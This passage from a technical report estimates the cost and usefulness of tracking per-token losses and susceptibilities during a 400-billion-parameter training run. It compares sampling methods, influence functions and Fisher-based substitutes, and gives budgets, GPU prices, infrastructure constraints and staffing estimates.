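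Anchor Points was the best method at 10 questions and the worst at 1,000. It groups questions by how confidently a set of models answers them and keeps one question from each group. Yauney and colleagues suspect the groups were too uneven in size. With 1,000 groups on the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, 47 per cent of the groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth of the groups contained half of all questions. A tracked set with equal numbers of tokens from each cluster would have the same problem if the software averaged their losses without weights.

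*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a project that chose checkpoints using a small set of 36 questions, for which the sampling error is about ±16 percentage points. When the project used 500 samples, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. The checkpoint that mattered most still ranked first.

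The closest evidence on trajectories comes from Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They tested subsets of six benchmarks on 61 to 94 pretraining checkpoints from each of six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. They measured noise as roughly the sum of all movements between checkpoints, up or down, divided by the net change over the run. For random subsets, noise fell from 29.0 with 10 questions to 10.2 with 500. Choosing questions carefully can make a trajectory noisier than choosing them at random. One fixed selection of 100 questions, from a method called tinyBenchmarks, had a noise of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random questions.

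Hofmann and colleagues instead choose new questions for each checkpoint. They model the chance of a correct answer as $p = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. The information in an answer is $a^2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. Over a simulated training run, the most informative questions changed from very easy to very difficult. With 100 questions chosen this way, the noise fell to 6.1.

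Per-token losses need this adaptation less. A model may raise the probability of the right token from 0.001 to 0.01 and still answer wrongly. Its benchmark score then doesn't change, but the loss on that token falls by 2.3. Changing the tokens at every checkpoint would also interrupt the record of each token's loss. It is better to keep most of the set fixed and replace a small part of it a few times during the run. At each replacement, the software can measure one checkpoint with both the old and new tokens.

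The subset sizes from this research don't apply to per-token tracking, because all these methods are designed to preserve an overall score. The em dashes make up less than 0.01% of the tokens in the study by Gordon and colleagues, so a subset can reproduce the average almost perfectly without containing any. Nobody seems to have tested whether a subset preserves the trajectories of per-token losses or susceptibilities. The general findings on noise are more useful. If we treat each pattern as a small benchmark, 250 random examples of it are a sensible target. A sample of 10 million random tokens would contain about 770 of the em dashes.

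### A large set for losses and a smaller one for sampling

We recommend 10 million tokens for losses and, within them, a million for susceptibilities. Because the smaller set consists of complete passages from the larger one, every token with susceptibilities also has a loss at every evaluated checkpoint. The million tokens could have three parts:

- **600,000 random tokens** from the training mix, held out from training. They provide the estimate of $L$ and the best chance of noticing something unexpected.
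- **250,000 tokens from selected passages**, taken from small sources, difficult text and places where an earlier large model does much better than a small one.
- **150,000 tokens for known patterns**, such as repeated names, together with control passages that use invented names.

The Pythia-14M clusters don't need quotas, because the random part is large enough to cover them. If patterns are about as frequent as in the sample of 780,000 tokens, even a cluster of the minimum size has about 15 members among 600,000 tokens. The selected passages can then be chosen for patterns that are rarer still or that Pythia-14M never learned. Most of the other 9 million tokens should also be random, so that their losses can show changes in patterns too rare for the smaller set.

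Tracking fewer tokens reduces only the evaluation term in the cost formula for susceptibilities. The costs for all layers of the dense reference run at one checkpoint are as follows.

| Tokens evaluated at each draw | Sampling steps | Evaluations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $440,000 | $560,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 million | $440,000 | $56,000 | $496,000 |
| 260,000 | $440,000 | $15,000 | $455,000 |
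| 10,000 | $440,000 | $560 | $441,000 |

Tracking a million tokens instead of 10 million saves about $5 million at ten checkpoints. Tracking 10,000 would save only another 11 per cent, and a random set of that size would probably contain at most one em dash. A much smaller set makes sense only if a cheaper method replaces the sampling steps, because evaluations would then account for most of the cost.

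The engineers can also save the weights at each draw, so that they can add tokens later without running new chains. For a restricted chain, they need to save only the weights that moved. At 2 bytes per weight, 400 draws for each of the 126 layers take about 320 TB, and 400 full-model draws take another 320 TB. Storing both costs about $13,000 a month, while repeating the chains for one checkpoint costs $440,000. While the weights are stored, measuring 100,000 more tokens for a new pattern costs about $5,600.

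## Replacing or reducing the sampling

With a million tracked tokens, the sampling steps account for nearly nine tenths of the cost of a susceptibility measurement. A planner can cut this cost by running fewer chains, using one set of chains for the whole model, or doing without chains. The cheapest substitutes do not measure susceptibilities, but they cost a few dollars per checkpoint, compared with $500,000 for measuring all layers of the dense reference run.

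### Skipping unnecessary work

One way to reduce computation without changing the result is to skip the gradients that a restricted chain doesn't need. The forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter and token. The backward pass carries gradients from the output down to the component's layer, which takes 2 more operations per parameter and token if that layer is the first and almost none if it is the last. An average step therefore takes 3 operations per parameter and token instead of 6.

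Evaluations can also skip the layers below the component. Those layers stay fixed throughout its chains, so their output on the tracked tokens is the same at every draw and can be stored, which takes 33 GB for a million tokens. Together, the two changes halve the cost of measuring all layers, from about $500,000 to $250,000. The costs below assume complete passes, because research software may lack both optimisations.

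### Whole layers or a sample of heads

Measuring susceptibilities for the 126 layers instead of all 16,128 heads takes 1/128 as many chains. Each token then has 126 susceptibilities, which could be enough to tell many patterns apart, since the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M came from 32 components. For the mixture-of-experts variant, measuring 80 layers instead of 20,480 experts reduces the cost from 160 per cent of the cost of training to 0.6 per cent, or about $39,000.

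Measuring a whole layer at once obscures differences between its heads. If 128 heads share part of their response to a token, the shared part adds up to 128 times its size in one head, while independent differences between the heads add up to only about 11 times a typical difference. Opposite responses from two heads can cancel completely. The heads' query and output matrices also make up only about a sixth of a layer's weights, so the MLP may dominate the result. Measuring attention and the MLP separately in each layer costs about $1 million.

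A layer can also reveal something that single heads miss. In an example from Ji and colleagues, two parts of a network have strengths $a$ and $b$ and produce the output

$$f(a,b) = a + b - ab.$$

The output is 1 when $a = b = 1$. It stays at 1 if only one strength changes, but falls to 0 if both go to 0. The loss would not change in a chain restricted to either part, but would change in a chain that moves both.

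The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B behave similarly. Switching them all off together had a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of switching off each one alone. The sum of their Fisher traces, which measure how sensitive the predictions are to each head's weights, correlated with the sum of the single effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). Adding up measurements of single heads therefore cannot replace measuring the group.

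Measuring eight randomly chosen heads in every layer costs about $4 million. The sample has a 1 in 16 chance of including any particular head. If eight heads share a function, it has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For the same price, engineers could divide each layer's heads into eight groups of 16 and measure every group. This is a better way to locate a change, although measuring single heads is more useful for studying what a head does.

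The engineers can also measure whole layers first, then measure individual heads only in the layers that change. Measuring all 128 heads of one layer costs another $500,000. If a single head is responsible, they can find it for about $55,000 by repeatedly splitting the remaining heads in half and measuring both halves, which takes 14 sets of chains. This search fails if two heads can replace each other, because the signal disappears once they are in different halves.

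Gordon and colleagues measured heads and MLPs separately, so their results don't show how much information would be kept by measuring susceptibilities for whole layers. Pythia-14M has only six layers, so testing this would take six more sets of restricted chains. Researchers could then check whether tokens from the same published cluster also have similar layer susceptibilities.

### Covariances between token losses

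The next option gives up components altogether. The Bayesian influence function compares the losses on two tokens or examples over draws from a whole-model chain:

$$\mathrm{BIF}_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl[\ell_i(w),\,\ell_j(w)\bigr].$$

If the losses on tokens $i$ and $j$ tend to rise and fall together, this value is negative, and giving token $i$ more weight in the data should lower the loss on token $j$. One set of chains provides the covariances for every pair of tracked tokens and costs about $4,000 per checkpoint with the Pythia-1.4B sampler settings and a million tokens. A susceptibility measurement already includes full-model chains, so these covariances require no extra sampling if the software keeps the chains' traces.

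In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated these functions for single tokens in Pythia-2.8B. Tokens with strongly correlated losses included translations ("She" and "elle"), a digit and its spelling ("3" and "three"), and related words such as "objectives" and "goals". These pairs suggest the method captures meaning as well as spelling, but they are selected examples and don't show how often it finds a sensible match.

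In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use the same covariance without the minus sign to map a whole data set. In theory, two tasks that depend on separate weights have uncorrelated losses. They tested this on a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each task. Among 10,000 inputs, additions and divisions formed two clusters, and the covariances between the tasks were close to zero. A small third cluster contained divisions of zero, which always give zero.

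In the image model Inception-v1, the map broadly matched the hierarchy of image categories, and its changes during training would be useful to monitor. At initialization it had no visible structure. At early checkpoints it separated animals from objects, and later it grouped the dogs and then made finer distinctions. Neither test involved a language model.

Both methods show which inputs depend on the same weights, but not where those weights are. For example, if closing brackets and closing quotation marks start to form one group, the covariances can't show whether an attention head in layer 10 or an MLP in layer 90 is responsible. Locating the weights requires restricted chains, though perhaps only for a few layers.

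The published speed tests by Kreer and colleagues used four short chains of 500 draws each, one after every step, with batches of 32 sequences of 150 tokens. At each draw, the software evaluated 400 training sequences and 18 queries of the same length. On the dense reference run, these settings take 86 GPU-hours (about $170), or 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the training computation, but they cover only 63,000 tokens. Covering a million tokens raises the cost to about $2,300, nearly all of it for evaluations.

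These chains may be too short. With their step size and localization, plain SGLD needs about 1,300 steps for the influence of its starting point to fade in a flat direction, which is well over 500. Neighbouring draws are also only one step apart, so 2,000 draws contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. While a chain is still moving away from the checkpoint, many losses rise together, which can make unrelated tokens look connected. The susceptibility estimate subtracts the average loss at every draw, which removes the part of this rise that all tokens share.

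Single pairs of tokens would be unreliable evidence even with independent draws, and groups of many tokens are better. With 2,000 draws, a correlation near zero has a standard error of 0.022. Among the 500 billion pairs in a million tokens, about 30 million would exceed four standard errors by chance.

### Comparison with EK-FAC

Classical influence functions estimate the effect of extra training data without sampling. For two examples $i$ and $j$, the estimate is

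$$\mathrm{IF}_{ij} = -\nabla\ell_j^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i.$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ gives the direction in which example $i$ pushes the weights. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, makes the movement large in flat directions and small in steep ones. The gradient $\nabla\ell_j$ converts this movement into a change in $\ell_j$. Neural networks have completely flat directions, which leave $H$ without an inverse, so researchers usually add a constant $\gamma$ to its diagonal. Kreer and colleagues show that, for approximately Gaussian draws around a minimum, the leading term of the Bayesian version is the same formula, with the localization strength as $\gamma$.

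For 400 billion parameters, the Hessian $H$ would have 1.6 × 10²³ entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) builds a manageable approximation in three steps. First, it replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which describes how the model's predictions respond to weight changes, and ignores interactions between layers. Second, it approximates each layer's part by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Third, it corrects the approximation's eigenvalues, which measure the curvature in each direction. More data can't remove the errors from the first two steps.

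The software has to fit these matrices before it can calculate any influence. For the Pythia models, it processed a million data points from the Pile, and the saved result took 41 GiB for Pythia-2.8B. That is about 16 bytes per parameter, slightly more than a full training state. At the same ratio, the dense reference model would need 6.3 TB. Factorization time grows with the cube of the layer's width, so a model six times as wide takes over 200 times as long per matrix.

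On four A100 GPUs, the Bayesian method with 2,000 draws was two orders of magnitude faster than EK-FAC for the largest Pythia models tested. The gap seems to depend partly on the software, because one training pass over a million sequences of 150 tokens takes only about three times as much computation as the whole Bayesian run. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the factorization and from a memory-saving mode that moves some work to the CPU. The test also had few queries, and EK-FAC is more efficient when many queries share one fit. Monitoring suits EK-FAC poorly in this respect because every checkpoint needs a new fit.

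To measure each method's accuracy, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and compared the resulting losses with the method's predictions. A score of 1 would mean that the method ranked the losses perfectly.

| Method | Score on Pythia-14M | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
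| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

For language, the Bayesian method scored half as high as EK-FAC, even with the best sampler settings from a wide search. For an image classifier with 2 million parameters, the methods scored about the same, but EK-FAC was around five times faster. Kreer and colleagues attribute the poor language result to immature sampling practice and expect better samplers to close the gap. That is plausible, but the speed comparison on larger models includes no retraining, so it can't show whether the faster method's predictions are accurate for those models.

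### Gaussian noise instead of chains

A project can keep the definition of susceptibility but replace the chains with independent Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. Without sampling steps, measuring all layers costs about $56,000 per checkpoint. Measuring all heads would still cost $7.2 million, or 14 per cent of the training cost.

A short calculation shows what this version measures. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and curvature of the average loss for the component's weights. Let $a$ and $B$ be the gradient and curvature of a token's excess loss. For small noise, the susceptibility is

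$$\chi \approx -\sigma^2\, g\cdot a \;-\; \frac{\sigma^4}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(HB).$$

At a minimum of the loss, $g$ is zero and only the second term remains. It shows whether the token's excess loss curves upwards in the same directions as the average loss, and the steepest directions contribute most. In SGLD, the loss gradient limits movement in those directions, so flatter ones contribute more. This may explain why different components look more alike with Gaussian noise than with SGLD.

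Gordon and colleagues ran this version on Pythia-14M by setting $n\beta$ to zero, as the control that produced 288 clusters instead of 510. For the same component, the two kinds of susceptibility had a low to moderate correlation. The Gaussian clusters also contained less varied tokens, with an average entropy of 0.94 versus 1.23 for the full method. In HTML, the full method separated the characters that open a tag from those that close one, but the Gaussian version found one cluster for closing tags and none for opening tags.

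The noise in this test was probably too strong, since a $\gamma$ of 300 moves typical weights by several times their magnitude. Gaussian draws make a smaller scale easy to choose, because they need no step size and no time to settle. Ji and colleagues tested different noise scales on 33 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints, with 256 draws for each case of one component at one checkpoint. With noise of 2.5 per cent of the typical weight, all draws preserved the model's predictions in 99.96 per cent of cases. This share fell to 88.5 per cent with 10 per cent noise and to 52 per cent with 20 per cent noise.

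With weaker noise, the token's gradient causes most of the change in its loss, which makes the small curvature effect harder to measure. Ji and colleagues cancel the gradient's contribution by pairing each random displacement with its mirror image. The same technique should work for Gaussian susceptibilities, and testing it on Pythia-14M would show how many of the missing clusters reappear at a safer noise scale.

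Reweighting avoids running SGLD chains by drawing Gaussian noise and giving low-loss draws more weight in the averages. Ji and colleagues found that the method works only while these weights differ little between draws. The local posterior is then almost the same as the Gaussian noise, so reweighting is least reliable where the loss gradient affects the posterior most.

### Gradient similarity

Gradient similarity, the second-best method in the retraining test, is the dot product of two examples' loss gradients. It omits the Hessian, so it ignores how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It approximates covariances between token losses under small Gaussian noise, where the leading term is $\sigma^2\,\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j$. It is a worse substitute for susceptibilities because their leading term contains the gradient of the average loss, which is close to zero near a minimum.

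Computing a separate gradient for each of a million tokens, with an average context of about 500 tokens, takes about 570 GPU-hours on the reference model, or $1,100. Storing the gradients is harder, because each has 400 billion entries. Random projections can compress each one to a few thousand numbers while approximately preserving dot products between gradients. Kreer and colleagues cite TrackStar, which used this method with an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of training data. TrackStar's index takes up to 87 TB, but storing 4,096 numbers for each of a million tracked tokens would take only 8 GB.

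A dot product is a sum over weights, so the software can calculate it separately for each component. That would show which layers respond similarly to two tokens, which whole-model covariances can't. But it would require a separate compressed gradient for each component. The method might also favour simple patterns. Gordon and colleagues note that when an earlier study clustered tokens by their gradients, most clusters grouped predictions of the same next token.

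### Fisher traces

Suppose Gaussian noise of scale $r$ moves only one component's weights, measured in units of their typical magnitude. If $F$ is the component's Fisher matrix, whose trace is the Fisher trace, and the noise is small, the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,F.$$

The trace can be estimated from gradients alone, without chains or separate runs for each component. If the next tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions instead of taken from the text, the expected squared length of the gradient equals the trace. One forward and backward pass per sequence gives an estimate for every component. By the operation count, a million tokens cost about $3, which is negligible even if the real cost is ten times higher. The result is an average over the text, though, so it doesn't show how a component responds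 to single tokens.

Ji and colleagues compared the trace with each component's causal effect on bracket matching in Pythia-1B. They measured this effect by setting the component's output to zero and calculating the KL divergence from the original predictions. They then correlated changes in the trace with changes in the effect between neighbouring checkpoints, after correcting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation over 144 components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 per cent of them.

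Most of this agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect of all components, the correlation was still 0.50. It was 0.26 when they used the effect of another component chosen at random. They also attributed 21 per cent of the changes in the trace to the component's own weights, 44 per cent to weights in later parts of the network and 35 per cent to weights in earlier parts. A rising Fisher trace can therefore indicate that something is changing in the model, but it is weak evidence that the component itself is changing.

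The gain Fisher is more specific. It multiplies a component's whole output by $1+g$ and measures how quickly the predictions change:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{g^2}{2}\,F_{gg}.$$

Changes in the gain Fisher had a median correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's causal effect, but only 0.12 with the model-wide trend. The close match isn't surprising, since setting the component's output to zero is the same operation with $g = -1$. Switching off all 16,128 heads of the reference model one at a time costs about $18,000 on a million tokens, while the gain Fisher for all of them could come from the same $3 pass as the Fisher traces.

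Ablation effects and susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated in Baker and colleagues' small transformer, so a good substitute for ablation may not work well for susceptibilities. If the same is true of larger models, the gain Fisher measures how much a component matters but captures little of what susceptibilities would add.

Ji and colleagues also estimated learning coefficients from the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, a method that in effect counts the directions steeper than a threshold. Changes in this count followed changes in causal effect fairly well for the 118 components outside the bracket-matching circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). As a circuit component becomes more important, its existing steep directions become steeper, which does not raise the count. This substitute would therefore miss the growing importance of the components that perform the task.

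All these correlations come from one model and mostly from artificial strings of brackets, and at least one result depends heavily on the text. For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated each component's learning coefficient with a Metropolis chain, which accepts or rejects each proposed move and so needs no gradients. The correlation between these estimates and the components' causal effects was 0.64 on the artificial strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They identified the circuit using only the artificial strings, so the network may process brackets in natural text differently. Before relying on a Fisher measure during a large run, engineers should compare it with ablation effects on the text they plan to track.

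### Cost and retained signal

The costs are for one checkpoint of the dense reference run and a million tokens. "Untested" marks what none of these studies measured.

| Method | Cost | What it shows about tokens | What it shows about components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD, all heads | $64 million | Clusters in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters | Responses of single heads |
| SGLD, eight heads per layer | $4 million | Untested | Responses of the sampled heads only |
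| SGLD, all layers | $500,000 | Untested | Responses of layers; information lost about heads untested |
| Gaussian noise, all layers | $56,000 | 288 clusters instead of 510 with heads and MLPs in Pythia-14M; whole layers untested | Less distinct responses in Pythia-14M; whole layers untested |
| SGLD, whole-model covariances | $4,000 | Related words in Pythia-2.8B; match with susceptibility clusters untested | Nothing |
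| Gradient similarity | $1,100 | Retraining score of 0.198 for sequences in Pythia-14M; single tokens untested | Untested |
| Gain Fisher | about $3 | Nothing about single tokens | Changes in causal effect (0.97); match with susceptibilities untested |
| Fisher trace | about $3 | Nothing about single tokens | Mostly a model-wide trend (0.51); match with susceptibilities untested |

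## Putting a monitoring budget together

The budget varies widely with how much of the network a project measures. The four plans below are for the dense reference run. Each plan saves the weights at 154 checkpoints and records losses on 10 million tokens at each checkpoint. Three plans add sampling at 12 of those checkpoints, using a million tokens and the Pythia-1.4B sampler settings.

| Plan | Sampling at 12 checkpoints | GPU-hours | Share of training computation | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
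|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | None | 860 | 0.003% | $2,600 |
| Whole model | The whole model as one component | 24,500 | 0.1% | $73,000 |
| Layers | All 126 layers | 3.0 million | 12% | $9 million |
| Heads | All 16,128 heads | 380 million | 1,500% | $1.1 billion |

Every plan also requires storing 123 TB of weights, which costs about $30,000 a year at the assumed $20 per terabyte per month. In the losses plan, storage costs more than ten times as much as the GPUs. The head plan would occupy the entire training cluster for almost four years, so it is not realistic for a model of this size.

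Calibration requires additional compute. Finding settings for the whole-model sampler takes about 24,000 GPU-hours, which doubles the compute needed for the whole-model plan. The search for the layer plan takes about 120,000 GPU-hours but adds only 4 per cent to that plan's total.

For the mixture-of-experts variant, the losses plan takes about 110 GPU-hours and the whole-model plan takes about 3,100. Measuring its 80 layers at 12 checkpoints takes 240,000 GPU-hours, which costs $720,000. The weights take up 308 TB.

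Developers already use a few per cent of a run's resources on other checks. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that experiments with changes to the training software used up to about 3 per cent of the resources used for the training itself. In the reference run, 3 per cent would be enough for the losses and for layer susceptibilities at three checkpoints.

### The price of a GPU-hour

The cost figures in earlier sections assume $2 per GPU-hour, but $3 is now closer to the market rate for an H100. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites figures from the firm Silicon Data in which this rate rose from just below $2 in January 2026 to close to $3 in August.

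Prices depend heavily on the type of contract. One-year contracts cost $2.35 in March, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The cloud provider Nebius charges $4.50 on demand from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $5.19 in US regions in August for capacity that customers reserve and prepay, and an updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives $5.97 for October 2026. The dollar figures for computation could therefore be a fifth lower or twice as high.

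Newer GPUs do not necessarily make monitoring cheaper. Nebius charges 1.9 times as much for a B200 as for an H100, and AWS charged 2.4 times as much in August, so switching saves money only if the sampler speeds up by more than the price ratio. The B200's price has also risen faster, with Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* citing increases since January of 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. But the B200 has 192 GB of memory, so one machine with eight of them can hold the reference model's weights, which take two machines with 80 GB GPUs.

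A project should also reserve the GPUs before the run starts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. A developer who decides halfway through a run to measure all layers may not find 1,400 GPUs to rent.

### What each total depends on

Each plan has one uncertain input or design choice that matters more than the others.

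| Plan | Most important input | Example of a change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | What the archive keeps | Full training states instead of weights | Storage rises from $30,000 to $207,000 a year |
| Whole model | Steps between draws | Ten times as many | $640,000, or 0.9% of training |
| Layers | Steps between draws | Ten times as many | $81 million, or 108% of training |
| Heads | Number of heads | 8 per layer instead of 128 | $72 million, or 95% of training |

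The number of steps is the hardest of these to settle in advance. In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus reports that the number of draws needed grows much more slowly than the number of parameters, and that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements. If this holds at 400 billion parameters, 12 per cent is a fair estimate for the layer plan. But the finding comes from models with only billions of parameters, and mainly from estimates of learning coefficients. We would not commit to the layer plan until a calibration run has shown how long the chains need to be.

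The speed of the sampler matters almost as much. All GPU-hours here are based on 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which a sampler with small batches may not reach. At a quarter of that speed, the layer plan costs $36 million instead of $9 million. Running one restricted chain on 16 GPUs for an hour costs about $50 and gives the actual time per step. Skipping unnecessary gradients and storing the output of the fixed layers would halve the $9 million cost to $4.5 million.

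### Where the work runs and when results arrive

The measurements can run inside the training job, on separate GPUs during training, or after training has finished. The table assumes 16 GPUs for each chain that moves one layer and 128 for each chain that moves the whole model.

| Measurement | Inside the training job, per checkpoint | On separate GPUs, per checkpoint | After training, all checkpoints on the training cluster |
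|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Training stops for 1.7 seconds, plus the time to switch to evaluation and back | 23 minutes on 16 GPUs | 23 minutes |
| Whole-model sampling | Training stops for 4 hours | 15 hours on 128 GPUs | 4 hours |
| All layers | Training stops for 31 hours | 7.5 days on 1,400 GPUs | 11 days |

Sampling should run outside the training job. If training paused for each measurement, the four whole-model chains could use only 512 GPUs, and the other 11,000 would sit idle for four hours. Each measurement would take up 45,000 GPU-hours to do 2,000 GPU-hours of work. Measuring all layers uses the cluster better, because 504 chains can run at once, but pausing for 12 of these measurements would delay the end of the run by more than two weeks.

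Separate GPUs avoid the pauses, but taking 1,400 GPUs out of the training cluster to measure layers lengthens the run from 90 days to 102. Spare machines are a cheaper source. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes the cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 60 machines plus three spares. With the same proportion of spares, the reference run would have 580 extra GPUs, which could provide 1.25 million GPU-hours over 90 days. That is ample for the losses and the whole-model plan but less than half of what the layer plan needs. The monitoring jobs would have to give up a machine whenever training needed it. Some spares would be machines that operators had removed from training because they were slow, but a slow machine would delay only its own chain.

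The developers who describe their monitoring mostly evaluate checkpoints while training continues. The Ling project rebuilt its evaluation software to do this on machines allocated for each task. The new software cut the time per checkpoint by more than two thirds, and results arrived within hours instead of days. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B trained for 21 days and used 161,000 GPU-hours. Its developers ran five benchmarks and four interpretability metrics every 50 billion tokens, or 24 times in all. These examples support the losses plan, which needs the same kind of evaluation job, but they don't show that sampling during a large run is practical.

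The wait for the next checkpoint also affects whether a result arrives in time to change the run. With 12 evenly spaced measurements, a change begins on average 3.75 days before the next measurement, and measuring all layers then takes another 7.5 days. If engineers then returned to the point where the change began, they would discard 11 days of training, worth $9.4 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Whole-model sampling reduces the average total delay to 4.4 days and the value of the discarded training to $3.7 million.

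Per-token losses can reveal a change much sooner than susceptibilities. With 154 evenly spaced checkpoints, the average delay before detection is about 7 hours, during which the run spends $260,000 on training. Evaluating all 2,700 recovery saves adds $42,000 in GPU time and shortens the delay to 47 minutes, or $27,000 of training. Waiting for two more saves to confirm the change adds another hour and a half. A project that wants to be able to intervene should therefore evaluate every recovery save, even if it archives only 154 of them.

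Engineers also have a clearer way to respond to changes in losses than to changes in susceptibilities. If losses jump on many tokens, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that seem responsible. If a layer's susceptibilities change, the layer may just have learned something, and there is no standard remedy. It is therefore reasonable to measure susceptibilities after the run, when engineers can use the complete loss record to choose the 12 checkpoints. The results would come too late for that model but could still influence the data and schedule for the next one.

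### The engineering work

The first task is converting checkpoints from the training layout to the evaluation layout without changing the model's predictions. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of training a small Tamil language model, describes a test that compared the logits of the step 8,000 checkpoint before and after conversion to another format. They differed by at most 0.0051, below the project's limit of 0.018, and the most probable token was the same at every position. A logit error of that size can change a token's loss by at most 0.0102, far less than the drops a monitoring plan looks for. A frontier project should run the same test on every new layout, including the one for sampling.

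The sampler has to work with the training code, since only that code already spreads the model's gradients over many GPUs. Engineers have to add the SGLD update and a way to keep most weights fixed, then test the noise on different GPU layouts. None of this is necessary for the losses plan.

Recovering from failures is simpler in sampling than in training. *Checkmate* (2025), a checkpointing paper, cites a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per GPU-hour for the training of Llama 3. The Solar Open cluster had 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours on 480 GPUs, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per GPU-hour, although operators caused some of them deliberately. At these rates, measuring all layers at one checkpoint would involve five to nine failures. Each would stop only one of the independent chains, and restarting that chain from the beginning would waste about 250 GPU-hours on average. Frequent saves are therefore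 unnecessary, because the failures would waste less than 1 per cent of the measurement's GPU-hours, though a restart late in the measurement could delay the results by more than a day.

Automatic restarts still need supervision. On the Solar Open cluster, only 4 of 12 sequences of automatic retries ended in a working session. Manual recovery succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, and its median downtime was 3.3 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for automatic retries. With so few cases, the difference between the two is uncertain. Monitoring software should try a failed sequence once or twice more on other machines and then alert someone.

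Reading the weights can also slow down the training job if both use the same storage. On 1,400 GPUs, 87 chains could start at once and would read 70 TB in total. This would take 8 minutes at the average speed Lablup measured when sessions on the Solar Open cluster restarted, and a recovery save might have to wait during that time. A storage bottleneck on that cluster appeared with about 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. A project should therefore test the sampler at full size, start the chains in small groups, and keep the weights in main memory for the next chain.

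Access to the weights needs more care than in ordinary evaluation, because each archived checkpoint is a complete copy of the model. The Agaram project copied its newest checkpoint to a machine of its own about every two hours. That is a sensible precaution for a small model on rented hardware, but for a closed frontier model, every extra place that holds the weights is another target for theft. The evaluation and sampling jobs should be allowed to read the archive but not to change it or copy it elsewhere. People who study the results need only the losses, which take up 6.2 GB for all 154 checkpoints. Saved draws from a well-calibrated sampler need the same protection as the checkpoints, because they predict almost as well as the checkpoints do.

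Finally, someone has to examine the alerts. Suppose the software tests 500 patterns at 154 checkpoints, the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nothing unusual happens. With a threshold of three standard errors, it raises about 200 false alarms during the run, more than two a day. With four standard errors, it raises about five. Testing the patterns at all 2,700 recovery saves with the four-standard-error threshold raises the number to about 85, roughly one a day, which one engineer can handle. This engineer needs quick access to the teams responsible for data, training and storage, because a problem in any of these areas can cause a jump in the losses. For Solar Open, five organisations shared one monitoring system, and Lablup says this arrangement led to the discovery of the storage bottleneck.

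### How many people it takes

Published staffing figures are only a rough guide to the effort of building a sampler. Timaeus, which developed much of the sampling work, had eight employees, with plans for up to 12, and about $2.5 million in funding for 2025, which paid for theory and other research as well as software. It hoped to reach models with tens or possibly hundreds of billions of parameters that year, but the largest published measurement of components is still on a model with 1.4 billion. This suggests that a sampler for the reference model would take more than a few weeks to build.

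We estimate that the losses plan would take half a person-year, the whole-model plan two person-years and the layer plan three. These are judgements and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Dividing the Timaeus budget by ten employees gives $250,000 per person-year, including some computation, though a frontier developer probably pays more.

| Plan | Staff | Computation, including calibration | One year of storage |
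|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $125,000 | $2,600 | $30,000 |
| Whole model | $500,000 | $145,000 | $30,000 |
| Layers | $750,000 | $9.4 million | $30,000 |

Staff are the largest expense in the two cheaper plans. Tracking fewer tokens or running fewer evaluations would save very little in those plans, but reusing the developer's existing conversion and evaluation software could save a large part of the budget. Spending months making the sampler more efficient is worth the expense only in the layer plan.

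### What to save first

A project that can't afford everything should start with whatever it can't recreate later.

1. **Data order, random seeds and software versions.** Exact replay depends on them, and so does tracing a drop in loss to a particular document. An 8-byte number for every sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 29 GB for the whole run. The project also has to keep the tokenized text, which takes 60 TB at 4 bytes per token and costs about $14,000 a year.
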